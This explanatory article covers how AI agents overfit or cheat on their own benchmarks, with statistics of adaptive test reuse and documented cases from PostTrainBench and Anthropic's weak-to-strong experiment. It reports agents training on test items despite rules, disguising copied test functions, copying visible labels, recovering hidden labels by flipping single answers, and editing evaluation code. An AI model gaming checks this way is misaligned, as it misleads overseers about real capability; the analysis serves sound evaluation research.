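# Stopping and detecting AI agents that train on their own benchmark: holdouts, sequestered test sets and pre-registration

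## What it means for an agent to train on its own test

A machine learning model can do very well on the examples it learned from and still fail on new ones. Developers guard against this by dividing their data into three sets. The model learns from the training set. Developers keep the validation set out of training and use it to compare versions of the model, for example to choose a learning rate, a mix of data or when to stop training. They keep the test set aside until the end. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) describes the textbook workflow, in which developers choose a model with the training and validation data and then use the test set once. Any data kept out of training for use in evaluation is called a "holdout".

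A benchmark is a fixed test set with a scoring rule, usually public, on which developers compare their models. MMLU, one of the best known, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions at college level. A benchmark score estimates how often a model would pass similar items from the same source. If a model passes 1,000 of 2,000 items, the estimate is 50%. Any sample also has quirks that arise by chance. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues call these idiosyncrasies in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* and point out that they would vanish in a new sample. A high score may reflect ability or a lucky match with the quirks, and the score alone doesn't show which.

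The textbook rule in statistics is to keep test data locked away, but practitioners have generally put their test sets on the internet, according to the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Model rankings still held up surprisingly well, though absolute scores did not carry over from one dataset to another.

### The loop

Agents, meaning AI systems that plan, write and run code over many steps with little human input, now run this cycle of training and scoring by themselves. A well-known version is autoresearch, a system built by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which Fortune described in March 2026. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) breaks the loop into steps. The agent proposes a change, such as a new setting or a different mix of data. It edits the training script, trains for a fixed number of minutes and reads the validation score. If the score has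 gone up, it keeps the change; if not, it restores the previous version. It then logs the result and consults the log before proposing another change.

Keeping a change and building on it is a promotion. A promotion is false when the change brings no improvement on fresh items.

Such a loop often uses the same items for several purposes. The algorithm in *MAGNET* (2026), for example, uses a single evaluation set to diagnose the model's errors, choose among candidates and decide when to stop. *MAGNET* warns that the selected model may come to specialise in that set. This is adaptive reuse, in which candidates are scored on the same items again and again and each new candidate depends on earlier scores. The danger probably grows as the run goes on, because real improvements get scarcer and more of the late candidates that score well do so only by luck. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) found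 from public logs of such loops that 70% of modifications helped in the first two iterations, but only 43% did from the sixth onwards.

Suppose a developer gives an agent 200 rounds to improve a language model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. PostTrainBench, a benchmark of how well agents can carry out the later stages of a model's training, sets tasks of this kind. In each round the agent may change anything about the training, and then it learns the new model's score on a search set of 2,000 pass-or-fail items. A separate custodian holds a sequestered test set of 2,000 more items from the same source. Neither the agent nor the developer can read these items, and the custodian scores models on them only under set rules. If the agent's final model scores 53% on the search set and 50% on fresh items from that source, the 3-point difference is the optimism gap.

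### Three routes from the test to the model

Test-set leakage is any path by which information about test items reaches the model or the choices that shaped it. The three main paths differ in what the agent has to do.

**Contamination** means that test items, or close copies of them, are in the training data. An agent can add them directly if it can read the search set, or unknowingly by downloading a public dataset that includes them. The agent's access and instructions both matter. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents a neutral prompt and showed them only scores, they saw no overfitting on any of eight datasets. They then let agents see the validation examples and told them to maximise validation accuracy by any means. The validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result at 38 of 102 checkpoints, often because the agent had trained on validation items.

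Sometimes the agent skips the training and copies the answers. *Chasing the Public Score* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, in a run on a task in reading old Japanese script, built its submission from the visible evaluation labels. It scored a perfect 1.00 on the public items and 0.00 on the private ones. With an added prompt about a held-out test, the agent decided not to train on the labels but still copied them into its submission.

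**Selection on chance** requires no access to the items. The agent tries many changes and keeps the ones that happen to suit the search set. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let teams of agents work on an open research problem. The agents could score their work against a test set without limit, but the researchers had removed the test labels from their workspace. In an extreme case, an agent trained the same model with many random seeds (the numbers that fix the arbitrary choices in a training run), kept the seed that scored best, used that model to train the next generation, and repeated the cycle. The researchers note that unlimited scoring essentially made their test set a validation set.

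**Answer recovery** uses the scoring interface to find hidden labels. On a task with two possible answers, an agent can submit its predictions twice with a single answer changed, and the higher score reveals the correct label. The agents of Wen and colleagues also did this, after identifying the five test examples they were least sure of. If the 2,000 search items were yes/no questions and the scorer accepted a file of answers, each flipped answer would change the score by 0.05 percentage points. One baseline submission and 199 flips would reveal 199 answers. A model at 50% accuracy would have about half of those wrong, so correcting them would add about 5 points with no change to the model. This is much harder when the scorer runs the model itself and accepts no answers from the agent.

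Only answer recovery requires something like intent, in the limited sense that the only reason to flip one answer at a time is to learn the answers. Contamination can be deliberate or accidental. Selection on chance requires no intent. Both a scrupulous agent and a ten-line script that keeps every change with a higher score will do it.

It is harder to say whether an agent is training on the test when it makes many tiny edits and scores each one. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes an experiment that gave agents a tool for scoring submissions against the test labels. A run was flagged as likely hill-climbing if the agent called the tool at least five times and at least half of the repeat calls followed file edits with no code run in between. Of 4,800 runs, 210 (4.4%) met this criterion. In the most extreme runs, the agent called the tool up to 111 times while tuning a regression.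 Almost no runs met the criterion on a multiple-choice astronomy task, where changing single answers would have been the most direct way to exploit the tool. So most agents did not search for answers when they had the means, at least in that setting. Selection on chance still happens in every run of the loop.

### The best of 200 equal candidates

Luck alone can shift a model's score. If the model's true pass rate is *p*, the standard error of its score on *n* independent items is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 2,000, this is 0.0112, or about 1.1 percentage points, so a single model with a true rate of 50% will score between 47.8% and 52.2% about 95% of the time.

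Now suppose that all 200 candidates have a true rate of exactly 50%, so the agent has achieved nothing, and that their errors are independent. The highest of 200 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.75 standard errors above the mean, so the best candidate will score about 53.1%, or 3.1 points above its true rate. This gap grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 2.1 points with 20 to 3.8 with 2,000. A random sequence of 200 scores will also contain about six record highs on average, counting the first, so an agent that promotes every record will log what looks like steady progress even though no candidate is better than any other.

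Assuming that candidates are independent overstates the inflation in a real run. Candidates in a loop share a base model, most of their training data and most of their code, so they tend to pass and fail the same items. Shared luck raises or lowers all their scores together, so only the items on which they differ can produce a spurious winner. If each candidate scores 50% and any two disagree on a fraction *d* of the items, their errors have a correlation of 1 − 2*d*, and the inflation is multiplied by √(2*d*). The inflation is then 1.4 points for candidates that disagree on 10% of items and 1.0 for those that disagree on 5%, compared with 3.1 for independent candidates. Horia Mania and colleagues suggest in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) that this kind of similarity is one reason heavily reused benchmarks have lasted better than theory predicts.

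Experimental results support this. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran loops of 200 rounds on 2,000 reused items, with up to eight candidates in each round, and promoted whichever candidate showed the largest gain. The optimism gap averaged 0.43 points. However, the candidates differed in quality. The runs achieved real gains of about 7 points, and with real differences of that size, luck has less effect on which candidate is promoted.

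The 3.1-point figure assumes that the agent only picks the best model, but an agent that combines models can gain more. The same 2019 paper notes that selectively combining *k* models can bias a holdout score by as much as √(*k*/*n*). Suppose an agent generates 200 sets of coin-flip answers to the 2,000 yes/no questions in its search set, discards every set that scores below half, and takes a majority vote among the 100 or so that remain. Each remaining set beats chance only slightly, but the vote combines these small advantages and scores about 57% on the search set. On fresh questions it scores 50%. Combining the best-performing models is ordinary practice in machine learning, and people can do it without intending to cheat.

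### Why a textbook test assumes a blind choice

The best candidate in the example scored 53.1%, which is 2.75 standard errors above 50%. By an ordinary significance test, a model with a true rate of 50% would have about a 3 in 1,000 chance of scoring that high. But the probability that at least one of 200 independent candidates scores that high is about 45%.

The test's calculation is correct for a candidate that existed before anyone drew the 2,000 items. Some items will happen to suit that candidate and others will not, without bias in either direction, and the standard error describes how much this chance usually shifts the score. The calculation no longer holds once the agent has picked a candidate because of its score, since the winner is disproportionately likely to be one that the items happened to suit. Dwork and colleagues state the general condition that confidence intervals and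 p-values hold only if the analyst chose the procedure without examining the data.

Demanding 200 times stronger evidence would correct for testing 200 candidates if somebody had listed them all in advance. In the loop no such list exists, because each candidate depends on how earlier ones scored. If the third candidate had scored a little lower, the agent would have dropped it, and the fourth would have been a different model. With one keep-or-reject decision in each of 200 rounds, there are 2²⁰⁰ possible histories, each leading to its own candidates. As Sun and colleagues put it, the candidates become functions of the evaluation set.

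Freedman's paradox, an old simulation recounted by Dwork and colleagues, shows how quickly this goes wrong. An analyst fits an equation to pure noise, drops the variables that look unimportant, and fits it again to the rest. After only this one round of adaptation, relationships that don't exist appear significant in the second fit. The safe remedy is a fresh sample for every question, but at 2,000 items a round the example run would need 400,000 items. Much of the statistical work on such loops is about limiting errors over many rounds with less data.

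### Goodhart's law

These failures are examples of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a pattern in data tends to break down once someone uses it to steer the outcome. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the law into four mechanisms, using *G* for the goal and *M* for the metric that stands in for it. Here *M* is the score on the search set and *G* is the pass rate on all items of the same kind.

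In *regressional* Goodhart, the metric is modeled as *M* = *G* + noise, so selecting for high *M* also selects for noise. This is unavoidable with any inexact metric, but it is mild. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says it seems to be the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule supplies a correction. If the candidates' true rates have a standard deviation of 1 point and the noise has one of 1.1 points, about 44% of any candidate's lead over the average is expected to be real, so a lead of 3 points should be read as 1.3.

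*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the metric in a way that bypasses the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters test scores, which doesn't improve learning. Accidental contamination is another example, because training on the test items raises the metric *M* but leaves the goal *G* roughly unchanged.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second party that has its own aims and responds to the metric the first party chose. Answer recovery is the clear example, and deliberate contamination is another. This was still hypothetical for language models in 2022, when Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton wrote in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that the models in their experiments were not powerful enough for such strategies, and that their results might break down once models were. Wen and colleagues' agents are powerful enough.

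The distinction matters in practice because the errors are distributed differently. The 2024 paper on Goodhart's law finds that when the gap between metric and goal follows a normal distribution, as sampling noise on 2,000 items roughly does, the law is weak, and a higher score still tends to mean a better model. When the gap has heavy enough tails, the best-scoring candidates can be worse than those just below them. Copied answers produce heavy-tailed errors, since a single exploit can give a useless model a score of 100%.

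*Extremal* Goodhart arises when selection pushes the metric into a region where its old relation to the goal no longer holds, and it matches none of the three routes. On a mathematics task, Wen and colleagues' agents found that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct, a shortcut that requires no knowledge of any particular test item. High-scoring ideas that exploited such patterns also did well on the researchers' out-of-distribution test data. A sequestered test set from the same source would have the same pattern, so the optimism gap could be zero for a model that had learned the shortcut but very little mathematics.

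## Documented cases of agents using their test data

The most detailed public record of agents training on test items comes from *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). In this benchmark, agents carry out post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which can only continue a text, into one that follows instructions. The researchers told the agents not to train on the test data, then checked whether they had complied.

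### How PostTrainBench works

Each run pairs one of four base models with one of seven benchmarks. The models are Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B, all with about 4 billion parameters or fewer. Two benchmarks test mathematics, at grade-school level (GSM8K) and competition level (AIME 2025). The others cover graduate-level science (GPQA), writing Python functions (HumanEval), calling software tools with the right arguments (BFCL), creative writing (Arena-Hard) and health advice (HealthBench). The agent gets ten hours on a single H100 GPU for each run, with open internet access but no starter code or training data. Rank and colleagues ran most of the leading agents three times on each of the 28 combinations, for 84 runs per agent, and ran the others once.

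PostTrainBench's instructions forbid training on the benchmark's test data, "neither questions, nor answers". They also forbid changing the evaluation script or fine-tuning any model other than the one supplied. But agents may run the evaluation script as often as they like, and it uses the same test items as the final evaluation. The rules therefore allow an agent to pick a model that scored well on those items partly by chance, so any PostTrainBench score may be somewhat inflated.

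In one published log, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions. It tested the untrained model on 20 HumanEval problems, and the model scored 0%. After the first successful round of training, the model scored 28.7% on 150 problems. After another round it scored 37.3%, and the agent submitted it. To avoid contamination, the agent also wrote a filter that removed training examples containing any of more than 70 function names from the test. The agent was allowed both to filter the data this way and to use test scores to guide its training.

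After each run, a judge, an AI agent running on GPT-5.1 Codex, reads the code the tested agent left behind. It gives one verdict on test data and another on forbidden models. Under the judge's instructions, agents may look at test questions and train on similar datasets that don't overlap with the benchmark, but they may not train on any part of the benchmark, even its questions paired with different answers. The instructions list unclear cases as violations, but they also require the judge to choose the verdict with the better arguments, so a doubtful case could receive either verdict. If the judge finds a violation, the run receives the score of the untouched base model.

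With those resets, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%. The untouched base models averaged 7.5%, and the versions their developers had post-trained averaged 51.1%. The later conference abstract of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent.

### What the judge flagged

All the agents showed that they knew the rule, and many restated it in their notes at the start of a run. When Rank and colleagues extended the evaluation to newer agents, the judge still raised 23 contamination flags across five agents. Twelve of these came from the 84 runs of Opus 4.6, the top scorer. GPT-5.3 Codex had one substantive flag, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had none.

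In the crudest violations, agents trained directly on the benchmark. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times and wrote in a code comment, "Repeat the data multiple times to overfit to GPQA".

Other agents wrote test problems into their data-preparation scripts, where the problems looked like synthetic examples. In one HumanEval run, Opus 4.6 added the suffix "_custom" to the names of the test functions but left their logic, descriptions and test cases unchanged. A search for the original names, like the filter Opus 4.5 wrote, could miss such copies.

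A subtler method was to study the evaluation and write new training data to match it. Kimi K2.5 read the HealthBench evaluation files, worked out how often each theme came up and what the grading criteria rewarded, and produced training examples to fit. Opus 4.6 went through its model's BFCL failures by item number and generated data aimed at each one. Rank and colleagues count this as contamination, although the judge's instructions allow agents to view the questions. Human developers do the same when they read through a model's errors on a validation set and collect more data of the kind it got wrong. That is good practice if the final score comes from other items, but PostTrainBench takes it from the same ones.

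The last kind of test data use was indirect. Opus 4.6 trained on CodeFeedback-Filtered-Instruction, a public dataset that contains problems derived from HumanEval. An agent can do this unknowingly, and someone reading the code sees only the name of a reputable dataset.

Agents could break a rule they had known at the start of a ten-hour run. The clearest example involves a rule about OpenAI's models rather than test data. Some of the benchmarks need these models for grading, and agents were not allowed to use them for anything else. About two and a half hours into a run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to use the models to generate training data. At around hour seven, after several failed attempts at training, it did so without mentioning the restriction again. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule was no longer in the text the agent could see.

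The judge checks for only two kinds of violation, but agents have committed others. In early trials with simpler instructions, an agent edited the evaluation software to inflate its scores. According to the changelog on the *PostTrainBench* website, the maintainers reran affected tasks for five agents in March 2026 because agents had edited the chat template, the fixed format used to present questions to a model. A check for test items in the training data would not have caught either kind of edit.

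### A test set labelled "train"

One group of violations was probably a mistake. BFCL, the tool-calling benchmark, is available on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. In that copy, the subset named "train" contains the evaluation data. GPT-5.1 Codex Max frequently failed to recognise this, and over 12 BFCL runs it trained on the evaluation data for three of the four base models.

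An agent trying to obey the rule will look for a training set, find one with the right name and use it. Rank and colleagues nevertheless describe this as a consistent pattern of reward hacking, a term they use for any way of raising the score without improving the model's abilities. The reset is right whatever the agent understood, since the score is equally inflated. But loading a mislabelled file is much weaker evidence of misconduct than disguising copied functions. Several other agents loaded the original BFCL dataset for training, and Rank and colleagues list those cases as direct use of the benchmark, though some may have been the same mistake.

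The BFCL results also depend heavily on the judge. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 30.8%, with a standard deviation across runs of 50.8 points. One would expect a spread like that if some runs scored near 90% and others fell back to the base models' 1.5%. In one of the headline successes that *PostTrainBench* reports, the same agent trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's own post-trained version. The judge presumably passed that run, since otherwise the base model's score would have replaced the 89%.

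BFCL makes up about 7.5% of the overall average, split equally among the four base models. A verdict that cuts the BFCL score for one base model from 89% to 1.5% therefore lowers an agent's overall score by about 1.6 points for a single pass through the 28 combinations, or about 0.5 points when three passes are averaged. Opus 4.6, in first place, was 1.6 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, in second.

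### How much the counts can show

The judge raised 12 flags in Opus 4.6's 84 runs, a rate of 14%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 8% to 23%. They were not independent, because eight of the 12 flags fell on HumanEval. Opus 4.6 had 12 HumanEval runs, three for each base model, and the judge never flagged it on SmolLM3-3B. If each flag belongs to a separate run, the judge flagged eight of the nine HumanEval runs on the other three models, but only four of the 72 runs on the other six benchmarks. The 14% average is far from the rate in either group, so it would be a poor forecast for a new task.

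Rank and colleagues suggest that agents may contaminate selectively, depending on how trainable a model seems, because no runs on SmolLM3-3B were flagged. If 12 flags were spread at random over 84 runs, a given base model would have none about 2% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because someone could have noticed a gap after the fact in any of four base models or seven benchmarks, and the clustering of flags on HumanEval makes gaps more likely. Testing the suggestion requires a new set of runs.

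The judge can miss violations or flag clean runs. Rank and colleagues acknowledge both errors but give no rates for either. False alarms are probably rare, at least on code written the way Gemini writes it, because Gemini 3.1 Pro completed three passes, or 84 runs, without a flag. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of clean runs, it would let 84 clean runs through only about 1% of the time.

The data don't show how many violations the judge missed. In many of the published examples, the agent described what it was doing in comments, such as the note about overfitting to GPQA or another that labelled two training examples "EXACT BFCL sample 69 and 70". Those cases are the easiest for a judge that reads code to find. It would be more likely to miss an agent that copied test items without commenting on it, or one that trained on a dataset with an undocumented overlap. The 23 flags are therefore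 best read as a minimum, and Gemini's zero as no *detected* contamination. If the judge catches only half of all violations and raises no false alarms, the true rate for Opus 4.6 would be 29%.

Rank and colleagues also conclude that more capable agents break the rules more often, noting that the top scorer, Opus 4.6, was the most frequent violator and used more sophisticated methods than weaker agents. The examples support the point about sophistication well, but the evidence on frequency is weak. Opus 4.6 had 84 runs, while Kimi K2.5 had 28 and scored only 10.3%. Kimi's violations covered four benchmarks. If each accounts for at least one flagged run, Kimi's rate was at least 4 in 28, or 14%, and Opus 4.6's rate was also 14%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost as capable as Opus 4.6 on this benchmark and had no flags. That difference is too large to be explained by chance, so something about how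 the developers trained or configured the two agents probably matters more than capability does.

A flag also doesn't show how much the violation raised the score. PostTrainBench replaces the inflated result with the base score and has no fresh questions for testing the flagged model. Measuring the inflation would require a second set of questions from the same source, like the sequestered test set in the running example.

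### Nine agents and a hidden answer key

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which the agents never had the test labels. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) summarises it, and Wen and colleagues, whose agents appeared in the previous section, describe it in full. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. It stands in for the difficulty humans would have supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

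Each method's score was the share of the performance gap it recovered. The score is (*a* − *w*)/(*s* − *w*), where *w* is the weak teacher's accuracy, *s* is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on the true labels, and *a* is the strong model's accuracy with the new method. A method that only matches the teacher scores 0, and one that matches training on the true labels scores 1. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and a combined 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000.

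The researchers had designed the test carefully. Each dataset had separate training and test portions. Some test examples came from a different source than the training examples or, for coding, were harder. The agents sent their predictions to a remote server, which returned a score. On the coding task, where the model had to judge whether a program was correct, the researchers balanced right and wrong answers at every level of difficulty so that the model could not infer the answer from difficulty alone. They also used programs written by several language models to avoid a bias towards one model's style.

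The agents bypassed some of these precautions. One worked out how to group the programs by the model that had written them, and which groups contained more correct programs. The variety of models was meant to remove one bias, but it introduced this one. A second agent realised that it could run each program against some tests to find out whether it was correct. The agents also chose the most common answer to each mathematics problem and recovered hidden labels through the scoring server, as described earlier. Anthropic says that its researchers detected these hacks and disqualified the entries.

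Most of the shortcuts would pass an audit like PostTrainBench's. Running a program to see whether it works uses no test labels and puts no test items in the training data. It is a sensible way to check a program, and it is a violation only because the experiment was about learning from a weak teacher. A reviewer has to understand the experiment's purpose to spot it, so Anthropic recommends that humans inspect the agents' methods as well as their results.

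Wen and colleagues found that capping the number of submissions suppressed the hacks only when the cap was extremely tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any cap loose enough to be practical, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and the same hacks appeared. The running example allows 200 scores, far above the cap that worked.

Some of the 0.97 may come from selecting lucky results, because the agents could query the test without limit, but luck can't plausibly explain most of the difference from 0.23. Luck gives the best of 200 equal candidates 3.1 points on 2,000 items. If the teacher scored 60% and the strong model could reach 80%, those points would add only 0.16 to the share recovered. Wen and colleagues also tracked the complexity of the agents' methods, since an accumulation of small tricks would suggest overfitting. Complexity rose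 early on and then levelled off while scores kept climbing, which suggests that the later gains didn't come from adding more tricks. This is only weak evidence against luck, because choosing a favourable random seed doesn't make a method more complicated.

Transfer to other data is stronger evidence. The agents had developed their methods on a chat dataset, in which the model predicts which of two replies people prefer. The researchers then applied the two best methods to mathematics and coding, allowing changes only to the settings. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline. A method that relied on quirks of the chat test items would not be expected to do this well. The second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on coding. Wen and colleagues attribute this failure to the method's heavy reliance on the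 strong model's own untrained predictions, which are much less accurate for code.

A trial at production scale was less successful. The researchers applied one of the agents' ideas to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training infrastructure, and gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full account identifies it as a technique that had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the chat data, so it was apparently not the method that reached 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect that asking the larger model for a single-letter choice between two replies was too crude a way to elicit its judgements. They also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit structure specific to the models and datasets where the agents found them. A sequestered test set drawn from the same chat dataset would share that structure, so it could confirm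 the 0.97 without predicting the weak result on Sonnet 4.

### Incidents and newer models since August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents worked together against the automated scorer of a hacking benchmark, apparently more to learn how it worked than to steal its answers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Keeping test items secret does not protect a benchmark from an agent that can alter the score.

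Informed by that incident, OpenAI then built an evaluation to test whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its assigned scope. According to OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

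The agents behind the PostTrainBench flags and the April experiment are several releases old, so their violation rates may well overstate what current models do when the rule is clear. However, OpenAI's evaluation measures whether agents exceed their authority, which is narrower than test-set leakage. An agent that stays within its authority can still train on a mislabelled file or on a public dataset with hidden overlaps. The strength of the 0% result also depends on the number of trials. Zero violations in 30 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to about 10%, and zero in 300 with a rate of up to about 1%. At 1%, a developer who launched 200 runs would still expect two violations.

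## How much repeated scoring inflates results in practice

With 200 equally good, independent candidates and 2,000 test items, luck alone raised the best score 3.1 points above its true value, but real candidates differ in quality and are not independent. Researchers reused test sets by hand for years before agents did, and their results are the longest record of how much reuse inflates scores.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

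CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled photographs for testing image classifiers. By 2019, researchers had been tuning models against the same test images for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, drawing images from the same sources and giving human labellers the original instructions. They then scored a decade's worth of models on the old and new sets.

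Every model did worse on the new images, but their ranking hardly changed. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the newest models clearly lost the least. The best model went from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. If tuning to the old test images had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning. Each extra point on the old test set came with about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet.

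Recht and colleagues divide the drop into three parts. The adaptivity gap is the part due to reuse, and corresponds to the optimism gap. The distribution gap arises if the new images come from a slightly harder population than the old ones. The rest is sampling error, which is at most about 1 point either way with 10,000 images.

They think the distribution gap explains most of the drop, because small changes in how they picked images changed the scores a lot. When they matched the new images to the originals on the share of labellers who agreed that an image showed its class, ImageNet accuracy fell by 11.8 points on average. When they picked the images with the highest agreement, it rose by 2.1 points. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later found a statistical bias in the matching. Correcting it left only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the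 drop unexplained. That remainder includes any effect of test-set reuse, along with any other unmeasured causes.

Harder images would also explain why the rankings survived. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model in which each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them. If two classifiers score 90% and 80%, their scores lie 1.28 and 0.84 standard deviations above the 50% mark on a normal curve. If harder images lower both by 0.4 standard deviations, the scores become 81% and 67%. The better classifier is still ahead, and its lead has grown from 10 points to 14.

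These experiments can't rule out that reuse raised every model's score by the same amount, because the rankings and slopes would be the same either way. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and say that testing for it probably requires old and new items from exactly the same population.

### Kaggle competitions

Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, randomly divides each competition's test set into a public and a private part. Participants submit predictions for the whole set, but after each submission they see only their score on the public part. Kaggle releases the private scores at the end and uses them to decide the winner. A developer uses the same arrangement when they give an agent a search set and sequester a test set from the same source.

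*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In 33 of the 34 that used accuracy as the metric, the two scores were close to equal across the whole range of submissions. The organisers of the remaining one confirmed that the split between public and private test data was not properly random. Among the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, two of the four largest accuracy competitions showed no clear deviation and two deviated by about a point, in opposite directions. Large gaps elsewhere mostly occurred with very small test sets, such as a public set of 90 items. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also finds that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variance.

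Roelofs and colleagues still found traces of overfitting. For each submission, they calculated how often a random split would produce a gap as large as the one they saw. In most of the big competitions, large gaps were more common than chance predicts. They were most common among the top submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, which is the pattern adaptation would produce, although correlated submissions can distort this test.

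The effects were so small partly because the test sets were so large. The most popular accuracy competition had 35,247 submissions and a public set of 249,344 items. Even if all the submissions had been equally good, with independent errors, the luckiest would have scored only about 0.4 points too high. With 2,000 items, it would have scored about 4.6 points too high. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum. For the agent with 200 rounds, a search set of that size would cut the worst-case inflation from 3.1 points to 1.4.

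The closest match to that agent among the four largest competitions is a speech recognition challenge with 3,171 public items and 24,263 submissions. Its top submissions scored about a point better on the private set than on the public one. That is encouraging, but a public set this small can easily be half a point harder than the private one by chance, which would hide about half a point of inflation.

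Averages over a competition can also hide what happens to one determined team. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson in which the team at the top of the public leaderboard finished eighth. The team said it had "played" the public leaderboard by adjusting its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, which an agent's loop does fully automatically.

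### Why reuse did so little damage

One explanation is that competing models are similar, so they tend to get lucky or unlucky on the same test items. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* found that image classifiers were highly similar and that this allowed a test set to be reused more. It also points out that similar models can still differ in accuracy, by as much as 15 points if they agree on 85% of images. High accuracy also limits inflation because it leaves less room for chance to change a score. On 2,000 items, the standard error is 1.1 points for a model that passes half of them but only 0.5 for one that passes 95%.

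This explanation should also apply to agents, whose candidates probably have even more in common than models from separate research groups. Agents are less certain to benefit from high accuracy, because developers often give them benchmarks on which the model still fails about half the items.

Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) argue in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that reusing a test set causes less overfitting when each question has more possible answers. On a yes/no question, changing one answer and watching the score reveals the label. With 1,000 classes, most changes replace one wrong answer with another, so the score stays the same and the analyst rules out only two options. They also proved limits on how much bias an analyst with no prior knowledge of the labels can produce, based on the numbers of queries, items and classes. A follow-up,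 *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019), settled how much overfitting is possible in such cases.

That protects against an analyst who is trying to recover answers. It does much less to prevent inflated scores when someone tests many candidates and picks the best. The standard error of a pass rate depends on the rate and the number of items, so if 200 candidates all have a true pass rate of 50%, chance will inflate the top score by the same amount on average whether each item has two possible answers or a thousand.

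The third explanation is that few analysts use every score in the most damaging way possible, which the pessimistic theory allows for. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Zrnic and Hardt, 2019) models the analyst's knowledge as a system that changes with each new result, and limits how it can change, for example by making older results gradually lose their influence. The guarantees against overfitting for such "natural" analysts are stronger than those for an adversary but weaker than those for a fixed list of questions.

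It is unclear whether agents are natural analysts in this sense. An agent that logs every result and rereads the log before each proposal doesn't forget much. Some agents have also behaved like the adversary in the theory. Wen and colleagues' agents, for example, flipped single answers to recover hidden labels. So how reassuring the human record is for agents depends on how the agent behaves, which can change with a new model or prompt.

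### Agents under ordinary score feedback

The most direct evidence on agents is a 2026 experiment by Bertran and colleagues, in which agents that saw only scores did not overfit on any of eight datasets. The tasks included predicting income from census records, classifying images and training a small language model. On each task, a Claude Opus agent worked for up to several hundred iterations, and the researchers scored its best models on a holdout it never saw. Validation and holdout scores stayed close throughout. In separate runs, the agent learned only whether a model had beaten the previous best, and the gaps between validation and holdout scores on the five classification datasets were between 0.0 and 1.9 points.

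Two features of the experiment made overfitting unlikely. The validation sets were large, with 5,000 to 50,000 examples against 2,000 in the running example, except in the language modelling task, which used 5 million tokens. The agents also seldom found an improvement, with only 41 new best scores across all eight tasks, between four and eight per task. Bertran and colleagues suggest that their agents often chose between quite different strategies, with effects large enough to distinguish using a crude signal. It is harder to tell which changes help when an agent spends 200 rounds on minor adjustments to one recipe.

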